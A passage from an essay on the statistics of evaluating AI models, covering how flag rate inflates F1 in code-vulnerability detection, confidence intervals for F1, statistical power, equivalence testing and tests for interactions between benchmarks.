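The larger datasets contain enough vulnerable functions to make F1 precise, but a large F1 gap can still accompany small differences in other metrics. On CodeXGLUE, GraphCodeBERT leads by 15.7 F1 points, and the standard error of the difference is under two points, so chance does not explain the lead. Yet its accuracy is only 1.3 points higher (62.8% against 61.5%), and the Matthews correlations are 0.25 and 0.22.

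To see where the 15.7 points come from, consider a detector that knows nothing. It flags each function with probability q, whatever the code says. Call the share of vulnerable functions π, also known as the prevalence. On a large dataset:

1. The share of functions that are true positives is πq.
2. The share that it flags is q, which is TP + FP.
3. The share that is vulnerable is π, which is TP + FN.
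4. Since F1 = 2TP / ((TP + FP) + (TP + FN)), its F1 is 2πq / (π + q).

This always increases with q, so a detector that can't tell the classes apart scores highest by flagging everything, which gives 2π / (1 + π).

| Vulnerable share | F1 when flagging 10% at random | F1 when flagging 50% at random | F1 when flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 46% (CodeXGLUE) | 16.4 | 47.9 | 63.0 |
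| 10% | 10.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Flagging every function would give an F1 of 63.0 on CodeXGLUE, higher than either trained model. CodeBERT flagged 22% of the functions and GraphCodeBERT 45%. Random flagging at those rates would score 29.7 and 45.3, a gap of 15.7 points, which is within a tenth of a point of the actual gap between the models. Each model beats random flagging at its own rate by about 13.6 points. The difference in F1 is therefore real and will replicate, but it comes almost entirely from how often each model flags functions.

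The accuracy gap, by contrast, may well be due to chance. GraphCodeBERT caught 330 more vulnerable functions but raised 294 more false alarms, so it classified 36 more functions correctly overall. The detectors disagreed on at least 624 functions, and a lead of 36 out of 624 has a p-value of about 0.16. Any further disagreements would raise the p-value.

The table shows that at a prevalence of 1%, indiscriminate flagging gives an F1 near zero, so a high F1 there can't come from a high flag rate. F1 on VLC is unreliable because there are only seven positives. A balanced dataset has plenty of positives, but a high flag rate can inflate F1.

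In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing worked examples for prompts that ask a language model whether code is vulnerable. On a balanced set of 90 C and C++ functions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B labeled every function safe when given no examples, and its F1 was 0. When given examples chosen from its own earlier mistakes, it labeled every function vulnerable, and its F1 rose to 66.7. Accuracy was 50% both times. A table showing only F1 would make this switch from one constant answer to another look like a large improvement. Hannan and colleagues report all four metrics and call the F1 of 66.7 misleadingly high.

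Milder cases than this are harder to spot. On 300 balanced functions from another dataset, DiverseVul, the same model scored 69.0 with examples that resembled the code being checked and 70.2 with a method that combined resemblance and mistakes. But accuracy was lower with the combined method, 59.7% against 65.9%, because it led the model to flag nearly everything.

Prevalence can also reverse an F1 ranking. Suppose CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT kept their CodeXGLUE recalls (32% and 58%) and their false-alarm rates on secure functions (13% and 33%) on code with fewer flaws. GraphCodeBERT's lead in F1 would shrink as vulnerable functions became rarer, and below a prevalence of about 10% CodeBERT would be ahead. At one vulnerable function in 500, CodeBERT would score 0.9% and GraphCodeBERT 0.7%, both useless. No detector's rates would stay this constant across codebases, but the calculation shows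 that F1 rankings can reverse between a balanced dataset and an imbalanced one without any change in what the models can do.

### Paired tests

One way to remove the effect of flag rate from the comparison is to test each detector on pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after developers fixed it. The detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

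Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, scored the same outputs both ways. They ran seven models on six sets of pairs, asked about every function three times and took the majority verdict. Each pair then has one of four outcomes: correct, both flagged, both cleared, or reversed (the model clears the vulnerable version and flags the fix). Here are five of the models on the largest set, 1,000 pairs:

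| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4 |

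GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 are level on F1, but Grok gets more than twice as many pairs right. GPT-5.2 has the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, but gets 8% to 12% of pairs right on those five.

Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 has a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flags both functions, and +0.16 with the share of correct pairs (interval −0.16 to +0.46). Cichoń and Dmitruk computed the intervals by resampling the 42 combinations. These combinations aren't independent, because the same seven models recur on every benchmark, so the intervals are probably too narrow, but the gap between the two correlations is so wide that this hardly matters.

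The share of correct pairs is also a flawed measure because it rewards random guessing. A detector that flags each function independently with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p). For a coin toss that is 25%, which is better than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on this set (the seven above and 61 smaller open ones). Such a detector is equally likely to reverse a pair, so its expected net score, which Cichoń and Dmitruk define as the correct share minus the reversed share, is zero for any p.

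This correction also changes how models rank. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, 20.7% to 17.7%. But it also gets 11.2% of pairs backwards, against 1.9% for Opus, so its net score is lower, at 9.5 against 15.8. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score includes zero, so it isn't clear, at least on this test, that they can tell a vulnerable function from its repair.

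Differences in flag rate will dominate F1 when models can barely do the task, and matter less when they can do it. Paired vulnerability benchmarks are hard because a fix often changes only a few lines, so the two functions in a pair are nearly identical, and some pairs can't be settled without seeing the code that calls them. In Hannan and colleagues' tests on 76 Python functions, GPT-5-mini reached an accuracy of 89.5% and an F1 of 88.9, which a model that couldn't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones could not reach at any flag rate. So I read the title of Cichoń and Dmitruk's paper as a claim about hard, balanced vulnerability benchmarks, which most current ones are.

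Scoring by pairs also doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Ranking the models on each of the six benchmarks by correct pairs gives 36 comparisons between adjacent models, and a paired bootstrap separated the models in only three. Most of the sets had 200 pairs, and one had 33. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend ranking two models only when the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, and never publishing a function-level score by itself.

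### Intervals for F1

A common mistake is to calculate the standard error of F1 as √(F1(1 − F1)/n), as if F1 were a pass rate over the whole test set. *BEACON* (2025), which labels accounts of cybercrime by the tactics involved, does this with n = 144, the size of its test set, and concludes that an improvement of 16 points or more on a label is very unlikely to be noise. That may be roughly right for a label that applies to most of the accounts. But if a label applies to only ten accounts, and the model finds five of them and raises five false alarms, F1 is 50 and its standard error is about 14 points, not the four that the formula gives.

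Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, show what the sample size should be. Set the true negatives aside and take the share of true positives among the remaining items:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F* is an ordinary proportion, and F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*). Because F1 always rises with F*, an evaluator can calculate a Wilson interval for F* and convert its two ends to F1. On VLC, CodeBERT's F* is six out of seven. Its Wilson interval is 49% to 97%, which gives an F1 interval of 65 to 99.

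There are three other approaches in common use. The delta method approximates F1 by a straight line near the observed counts and carries the normal approximation through it, which gives

SE(F1) = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

The bootstrap resamples the functions and recalculates F1 each time. The Bayesian method in Bowyer and colleagues adds one to each of the four counts, draws many plausible sets of true shares from the resulting distribution (a Dirichlet, the four-way version of the Beta), and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values. For VLC the methods compare as follows:

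| Method | CodeBERT (F1 = 92.3) | GraphCodeBERT (F1 = 72.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate formula with n = 924 (wrong) | 90.6–94.0 | 69.9–75.6 |
| Delta method | 77–107 | 43–102 |
| Bootstrap | 67–100 | 29–100 |
| Wilson interval for F*, converted | 65–99 | 40–91 |
| Bayesian | 57–96 | 35–88 |

The wrong formula makes a two-function difference look overwhelming. The other four methods all give intervals that overlap heavily, though the endpoints differ by ten points or more from method to method. With seven positives, the choice of method and prior still affects the intervals a lot.

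In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage and the bootstrap intervals had too little. The researchers again drew the true values from the Bayesian method's prior, which favours that method. On small samples, Lam and colleagues found coverage near 95% for the Wilson approach and far too little for the delta method, but at least half of their simulated items were positive.

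*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulates data with 10% positives, which is closer to vulnerability data. On test sets of 30 to 100 items, the plain bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%. Adding one artificial item to each of the four cells before resampling raised coverage to about 95% almost everywhere. The Bayesian method makes the same adjustment, so the improvement is unsurprising. VLC and Pidgin have a prevalence below 1%, which none of these simulations covered.

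### Testing a difference in F1

Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle a comparison of F1 scores or pass rates. The usual tool is the paired bootstrap. *MedSNIP* (2026) uses it to evaluate the checking of medical claims. The resampled differences can be skewed when F1 is close to zero, so for simple samples the researchers shift the ends of the interval to correct for bias and skew. When several items come from one answer, they resample whole answers. The equivalent for vulnerability detection would be to resample whole projects.

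The sign-flip permutation test, applied to the detectors' labels, suits very small samples better. On VLC, swapping labels matters only for the functions on which the detectors disagree. If they disagreed on two functions, there are four equally likely patterns of swaps, and two of these give a gap as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.5, the same as for recall. For the 3.3-point lead on LibTIFF, the p-value is 0.88 if the detectors disagreed on only ten functions (three vulnerable and seven secure).

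CodeBERT is therefore ahead on two small datasets and behind on the three large ones, and neither of its leads is distinguishable from chance.

A significant result also needs careful interpretation. The permutation test checks whether the detectors are interchangeable, and two detectors with different flag rates are not. On CodeXGLUE, it would correctly return a tiny p-value for F1, but that would not show which model is better at telling vulnerable code from secure code.

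If the detectors produce scores, the evaluator can avoid conflicting rankings by setting each threshold so that both detectors flag the same number of functions. TP + FP is then equal for both, and TP + FN is equal because the test set is the same. The detector with more true positives therefore has higher precision, recall, F1, accuracy and Matthews correlation.

### Which metric to use

F1 focuses on the rare class, so a detector can't raise it by correctly clearing thousands of easy functions, as it can with accuracy. F1 also falls towards zero if either precision or recall does, so on imbalanced data a detector can't easily score well by sacrificing one of them. It suits a team that cares about missed flaws and false alarms but not about how many secure functions the detector correctly cleared.

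F1 gives a missed flaw and a false alarm the same weight, which few security teams would do. A missed flaw may lead to a breach, while a false alarm may take perhaps half an hour of someone's time. On balanced data, F1 also rises with the share of samples flagged, and the score alone doesn't show whether a detector flags few samples or many. Guo and colleagues suggest using recall when the effort of checking alerts doesn't matter, precision when it does, and F1 only when someone needs an overall score.

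The Matthews correlation accounts for the flag rate. Random flagging scores zero on average at any rate, and the two models are 0.03 apart on CodeXGLUE instead of 16 points. (A detector that flags everything makes the formula zero divided by zero, which evaluators conventionally count as zero.) But the correlation still depends on prevalence. If the models kept their CodeXGLUE recalls and false-alarm rates but only one function in 500 were vulnerable, both correlations would fall to about 0.02. The correlation is also no steadier than F1 when positives are few. On VLC, it is 0.93 for CodeBERT and 0.75 for GraphCodeBERT. It is also harder to explain to someone deciding whether to install a detector.

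The area under the precision–recall curve requires no threshold. The evaluator ranks all functions from most to least suspicious and calculates precision and recall at every cut-off. A common version, average precision, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the vulnerable functions. Random ranking scores about π, so the baseline is 46% on CodeXGLUE and under 1% on VLC.

Average precision is attractive because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can affect F1 more than the choice of model. When Guo and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data instead of using the default, CodeBERT's F1 on CodeXGLUE fell from 43.3 to 9.6 and GraphCodeBERT's fell from 59.0 to 8.7, which reversed their order.

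Average precision needs a score for every function, which a language model that answers only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" doesn't supply. It also averages over cut-offs that no team would use. With seven vulnerable functions, each still contributes a seventh of the total. If six are at the top of the ranking and the seventh slips from 7th place to 14th, average precision drops from 100% to 93%.

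If a comparison must use one number, the Matthews correlation is probably the safer choice on balanced data, and precision at a fixed number of alerts is closer to what a team with limited time will experience. Publishing the four confusion-matrix counts for each model, along with the labels for each function, is better still. The counts fit on one line of a table, and readers can use them to calculate F1, accuracy or the Matthews correlation, with an interval for each.

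## Statistical power and how often the better model loses

The chance that the better of two models scores lower on a benchmark depends on the size of its true lead and the standard error of the score difference.

### The chance of a reversed order

Call the better model's true lead δ and the standard error of the difference SE. The chance of a reversal follows in four steps:

1. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh problems and fresh runs, the observed lead d would average δ and typically miss it by about SE.
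2. With more than a few dozen problems, d roughly follows a normal distribution. So (d − δ)/SE follows the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. The better model trails when d is below zero, which is when (d − δ)/SE is below −δ/SE.
4. Write Φ(x) for the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

probability that the better model trails = Φ(−δ/SE)

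Suppose one model is truly three points better than another at problems like HumanEval's, and both solve about half of them. With one run per model on HumanEval, the paired standard error is about four points, so the better model scores lower with probability Φ(−0.75), or 23%. Averaging many runs could cut the standard error to about 1.5 points and that probability to Φ(−2), or 2%. With one run per model, the better model would score lower about 34% of the time on 50 problems, 9% on 500 and 0.4% on 2,000.

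The formula splits ties between the two models. With 164 problems and a standard error of four points, the better model scores lower about 20% of the time and ties about 5%.

In the repeated runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the larger GLM model led by seven standard errors over about 150 runs of each model. Its lead shrinks by a factor of √150, to 0.57 standard errors, when each model is run only once. The formula then gives a 28% chance that the larger model ranks below the other, which is the share they found.

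With only a handful of positive cases, the normal distribution fits badly, but the probabilities are easy to calculate directly. Suppose detector A alone catches 20% of vulnerable functions, detector B alone catches 10%, and they agree on the rest, so A's true recall is 10 points higher. On seven vulnerable functions, the number in the VLC test split, A would lead about 55% of the time, tie 25% and trail 19%.

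### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Most evaluators want more than the right order. They want a lead too large to blame on chance. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level,

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−δ/SE − 1.96)

The first term is the chance that the better model has a significant lead, and the second is the chance that the worse one does. In the HumanEval example, power is 12% with single runs and 52% with a standard error of 1.5 points.

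Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which requires a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors, called the minimum detectable difference. If the true lead were exactly at the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead would fall below it half the time. Another 0.84 standard errors puts 80% of repetitions above the threshold.

| Problems | Standard error, one run each | Minimum detectable difference, one run each | Minimum detectable difference, averaged over many runs |
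|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 20 points | 5–10 points |
| 164 | 3.9 points | 11 points | 3–6 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 1.6–3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 0.8–1.6 points |

The one-run columns use Wang's rule for the paired standard error and assume that both models score near 50%. If both scored near 90%, the differences would be about 40% smaller. The last column scales the one to two points that Wang gives for HumanEval. The row for 50 problems is a little optimistic because the exact McNemar test is stricter than the normal approximation. With the Pidgin split's five vulnerable functions, that test has no power to detect a difference in recall.

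Someone building a benchmark can turn the calculation around and ask how many problems it needs:

N = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the difference on one problem, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 (before rounding). For single runs near 50%, V is about 0.25, so detecting a three-point lead takes about 2,200 problems, and detecting a one-point lead takes nearly 20,000.

Miller gets a smaller number from the same formula and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The worked example, which assumes no run noise, gives 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. It mistakenly uses 1/9 for V, when the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance instead of cutting it by a third, and 727 questions are enough. But adding the run noise from Miller's other example raises the number to about 3,600 with a single run of each model,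 or about 1,000 with ten runs of each.

Researchers have long reported differences that their benchmarks are too small to detect. Jarmak cites a 2020 analysis which found that many test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests, could not detect the small improvements researchers were announcing.

### Wrong signs and exaggerated leads

Low power also makes significant results misleading. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways this happens. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. A Type M (magnitude) error is a significant result that exaggerates the size of the effect. The exaggeration ratio measures this as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

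In 1,000 evaluations like the HumanEval example, with a true lead of three points and a standard error of four, the better model would lead by a non-significant margin in about 660 and trail by a non-significant margin in about 220. It would lead significantly in about 113 and trail significantly in about three, so roughly 3% of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

A lead has to reach 7.8 points to be significant, so every significant lead is at least 2.6 times the true lead. The average significant lead is 9.8 points, more than three times the true one.

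| True lead, in standard errors | Better model trails | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 6% | 24% | 9.4 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 12% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 0.3% | 80% | about 0.0001% | 1.1 |

Gelman and Carlin estimated the exaggeration ratio by simulation, and Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derived a closed form. With λ for δ/SE and φ for the height of the standard normal curve, the ratio is

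[φ(λ − 1.96) + φ(λ + 1.96) + λ(Φ(λ − 1.96) − Φ(−λ − 1.96))] / (λ × power)

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015 and the standard error was 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average. The survey had 2,972 respondents, so whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect.

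The true lead assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the evaluation, such as from a larger dataset of the same kind or the usual gap between successive versions of a model. Using the observed lead is circular, because a result that only just reaches p = 0.05 would always appear to have 50% power, and a lucky result would make the evaluation look well designed.

This need for an outside estimate is also the method's weak point, because a sceptic can assume a tiny true lead and make almost any significant result look unreliable. However small the true lead is, a two-sided 5% test gives a significant result in the wrong direction in at most 2.5% of all evaluations. It makes sense to try a range of leads and give reasons for them. For benchmarks, exaggeration is probably the bigger practical worry, because it appears at levels of power where sign errors have almost vanished.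 Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends these tools to others but would not typically use them directly, because they still depend on statistical significance.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

In the single-run HumanEval example, the difference between two models that are three points apart is not significant in 88% of evaluations. Real leaderboards have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on their 99 LeetCode problems and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. This does not mean that those neighbours are equal, because two models further apart in the ranking can differ clearly even when no neighbouring pair between them can be separated.

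Showing that two models are about equal requires a different test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The range from minus the margin to plus the margin is the region of practical equivalence. An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof:

1. Assume that A is better than B by at least the margin, and test whether the data contradict this at the 5% level.
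2. Assume that B is better than A by at least the margin, and test that in the same way.
3. Call the models equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions.

With the normal approximation, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the region. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.)

In the 12–7 split between A and B on HumanEval, A leads by 3.0 points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 7.4. With an equivalence margin of three points, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If all differences were equally plausible beforehand, a Bayesian analysis gives about a 48% chance that the true difference is within three points, a 51% chance that A is better by more than three points, and a 1% chance that B is.

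Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. With a three-point margin, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores must lie between −3 and +3 points. If the standard error is four points, the interval is 13 points wide and cannot fit, whatever the scores. Two truly equal models near 50% would need about 2,400 problems, with one run each, for an 80% chance of passing the test. A larger margin makes the test much easier to pass, so the evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results.

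### More problems or more runs

If new problems were readily available, an evaluator with a fixed number of attempts should use each attempt on a different problem, because repeating problems reduces only run noise. Suppose each model gets 500 attempts, both score near 50%, and run noise contributes twice the standard error of data noise, as Wang found on MATH500. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points if each model tries 500 problems once, and 3.0 points if each tries 100 problems five times.

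Good problems are expensive, however. Zhou and colleagues work out the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

runs per problem = √((run variance / data variance) × (cost of a new problem / cost of one attempt))

On their LeetCode problems, repeated runs become worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 attempts, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much as about 88. The exact number of runs matters little. If the ideal were 16, stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances, then using most of the remaining resources to add problems.

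That advice concerns a single model's score. In a comparison, both models tend to find the same problems hard, which cancels much of the data noise and makes repeated runs more useful. The same calculation applies, using the variances of the difference and the cost of an attempt by both models. If a new problem costs as much as 88 attempts by one model, the best choice at the MATH500 ratio is about 13 runs of each model instead of five. For two close versions of the same model on SWE-bench Verified, where Wang found a ratio of six between the standard errors, the best choice would be about 40 runs of each.

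Most evaluators can't add problems to a public benchmark anyway, so they can only decide how often to run it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement depends on σ, the standard deviation of the score between runs. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. For a one-point improvement, the steadiest configuration needs eight runs and the most variable needs 51. Running two agents 36 times each on 500 problems takes 36,000 attempts.

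This power analysis covers only run noise, so it applies only to a difference on those 500 problems. Wang's ratios give a rough estimate of the power for a claim about such issues in general. If the data noise in the difference is a sixth of the single-run noise, nine runs give about 72% power to detect a two-point difference. If the data noise is half the single-run noise, as on MATH500, power falls to about 35%, and no number of runs would raise it to 80%.

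Extra runs can also make an evaluation look larger than it is. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested ways of giving feedback to models that edit large files of R code. A pilot suggested 55 pairs of results per model, and the researchers collected 468 by repeating 36 tasks 13 times. Repeats of the same task tended to agree, so the 468 pairs carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that its statistical power depends on the 36 tasks, a number the researchers had not chosen by calculation. It also reports the minimum detectable difference for each model.

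Repeating a few tasks can help show how uncertain a score is, even when the repeats aren't needed to improve the score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each, where the evaluator can do only a quarter of the runs, or 1,100. If a model always gives the same result on a given task, one run per task yields the exact score for the whole plan, but the evaluator has to repeat some tasks to find out whether results vary. The paper's method is to run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then use the number of disagreements to set the width of the interval. On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, this gave narrower intervals than choosing 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals apply only to the planned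 tasks and runs, not to new problems.

### Choosing tasks to make small tests cheaper

A benchmark can also gain power if its problems separate models more clearly. *Signal and Noise*, an analysis of 30 benchmarks and 465 open models, found that small experiments led to more reliable decisions when the benchmark had more signal (separation between better and worse models) relative to noise.

Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, applies a similar idea to A/B tests of coding agents, in which a developer changes something and compares the new version with the old one. The method starts from a benchmark called DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks and four published runs of each task for most configurations of model and reasoning effort. It has four steps:

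1. For each task, draw one published run per configuration and measure how closely the results correlate with the configurations' scores on the full benchmark. Repeat this 10,000 times.
2. Rank the tasks by the fifth percentile of those correlations, so that a task ranks highly only if almost any single run of it is informative. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a correlation of 0.5 on this measure.
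3. Replace pass or fail with the share of new tests passed, and use linear regression to convert that share into an estimated score on the full benchmark. Tasks with smaller regression errors get more weight.
4. Go down the ranking and take every task that still fits the budget, then keep the set fixed for all later comparisons.

Conn estimates that nine tasks, run once by each model for a total of $113, would distinguish Claude Opus 5 at medium effort from Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort. The published runs of those two configurations cost $3,064. But the projected p-value is 0.047, so the expected difference barely reaches the significance threshold. A real test with those nine tasks would have only about 50% power, even though the models are 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark.

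Most of that saving probably comes from using a small test to detect a very large gap, rather than from the choice of tasks. By Wang's rule, which is only approximate for a gap this wide, about 24 randomly chosen tasks, each run once and scored pass or fail, would reach the same threshold and cost about $160 at the average price per task. Conn acknowledges that the experiments don't compare the chosen tasks with randomly selected ones, and that they use the same data to choose the tasks and to test the choice.

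Conn also used eight selected tasks to revise the instructions for an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. Thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 in total. With the final instructions, the agent cost $1.75 per evaluation, 58% less than the original $4.18. It was cheaper on all eight tasks, which gives a sign-flip p-value of 0.008. Its estimated score also rose, from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the p-value for that increase was 0.33.

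Eight tasks were enough to detect the change in cost because it was large and consistent, but they were far too few to judge the change in score. The standard error of the score difference was 5.9 points, so the minimum detectable difference was about 17 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 18, so the new version could be several points worse, and Conn says that the result does not establish equivalence. The standard error itself comes from published runs with a different scaffold, and changing the scaffold had moved the same model's estimated score on the same tasks by 21 points at low effort. Repeated tuning on eight fixed tasks may also fit the instructions to those tasks, so a developer would need new tasks to confirm the gain.

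## When an opposite result on a small dataset is a real difference

In Miller's invented comparison, Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval's 164. The paired standard errors are 0.7 and 2.1 points. Someone who needs a model for writing code has to decide how much weight to give the small dataset, and that involves three separate questions:

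1. Can chance alone explain the gap on the small dataset?
2. Do the true gaps on the two datasets differ? If so, there is an interaction.
3. Do the true gaps have opposite signs, so that each model really is better somewhere? If so, there is a crossover.

A crossover is an interaction that reverses the ranking, which most interactions don't do. If Galleon were truly two points better at mathematics and one point better at code, the size of the gap would depend on the dataset, but Galleon would still be the right choice for both.

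For these two models, the three questions have different answers:

| Question | Relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the HumanEval gap distinguishable from zero? | −3.1 points, standard error 2.1 | no (z = −1.5, p = 0.14) |
| Does it differ from the MATH gap? | 5.6 points, standard error 2.2 | yes (z = 2.5, p = 0.01) |
| Do the true gaps have opposite signs? | the weaker of the two leads, 1.5 standard errors | not established (p = 0.07) |

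Here z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero.

### Significant on one dataset but not on the other

Many people test each dataset separately and compare the verdicts, which Gelman and Stern warned against in a 2006 paper. One result can be significant and another not, even though the difference between the two is well within the range of chance. Galleon's lead on MATH is significant (p = 0.0004) and Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval is not, but it doesn't follow that the models differ at mathematics and are equal at code.

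Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. Most researchers would call p = 0.005 strong evidence and ignore p = 0.2, but these correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, a gap of only 1.5. If the estimates come from two experiments of the same design, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero (p = 0.28).

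If Galleon had led by 0.5 points on HumanEval instead of trailing, its lead would still have been significant on MATH but not on HumanEval. However, the two leads would have differed by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.2. That difference is too small to conclude that Galleon's advantage is smaller on code.

Testing each dataset separately can also miss a real difference between them. If one model led by 3.1 points on one dataset and trailed by 3.1 on another, with a standard error of 2.1 for each gap, neither gap would be significant (p = 0.14 for each), but the difference between the gaps would be (p = 0.04). *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes the same reliance on separate tests in cancer research, where investigators often conclude that a treatment works only in the group of patients for whom it was significant. It recommends testing the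 interaction, which is whether the treatment's effect differs between groups.

### Testing the interaction

When two datasets share no problems, the errors in their gaps are independent, so the variances add:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the gaps on the two benchmarks, with the models' scores subtracted in the same order. For MATH and HumanEval this gives (2.5 + 3.1) / √(0.7² + 2.1²) = 5.6 / 2.21 = 2.5. The 95% interval for the change in the gap is 1.3 to 9.9 points. If Galleon's true lead on MATH is exactly 2.5 points, the true gap on HumanEval could be anything from a lead of about one point for Galleon to a lead of about seven points for Dreadnought. It is therefore fairly well established that the gap differs between the benchmarks (the interaction), but not that Dreadnought is better on HumanEval.

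When both comparisons use the same items, their errors are correlated, so the evaluator has to calculate the change in the gap within each bootstrap resample. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) does this for two annotators' labels, scored against two versions of the answer key. In Hindi, annotator A leads by 3.97 points under one key (interval 0.65 to 7.14) and trails by 1.30 under the other (−4.39 to 1.55). The 5.27-point change is significant, but A's 1.30-point deficit is less than one standard error from zero. The paper therefore claims an interaction but not a significant reversal.

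With many models, an evaluator can test whether the whole ranking changes. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the performance of their code, measures how closely the rankings for different programming languages agree. It then shuffles the language labels within each problem and recalculates the agreement. If the real rankings agree less than the shuffled ones, the order of the models depends on the language.

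Whether two results show an interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose two models solve 60% and 50% of the problems on a hard dataset. The stronger model's odds of success are 1.5 times the weaker one's. If the weaker model solves 95% of an easy dataset and the ratio of the odds stays at 1.5, the stronger one solves 96.6%. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 1.6, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. A crossover is an interaction on both scales, because the model with the higher pass rate on a dataset also has the higher odds.

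A clear interaction makes an overall winner harder to name. Wang suggests listing one z-score per benchmark, checking whether they agree, and only then combining them. The z-scores here are 3.6 for MATH, −1.5 for HumanEval and −1.6 for MGSM. MGSM is the multilingual mathematics test, on which Galleon trails by 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. The combined z-score is 0.3 if each benchmark gets equal weight and 1.8 if each question does. Neither shows a winner, and the choice of weights matters a lot because the benchmarks disagree.

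### Testing for a crossover

Gail and Simon published the standard test for a crossover in 1985, for medical treatments that may help some patients and harm others. It works for models and datasets in the same way:

1. Divide each gap by its standard error and square the result. This gives 12.76 for MATH and 2.18 for HumanEval.
2. Add up the squares for the datasets on which one model leads, and separately for those on which the other leads.
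3. Take the smaller of the two sums and call it Q. Here Q is 2.18.
4. Compare Q with a critical value that depends on the number of datasets. At the 5% level it is 2.71 for two datasets and 4.23 for three.

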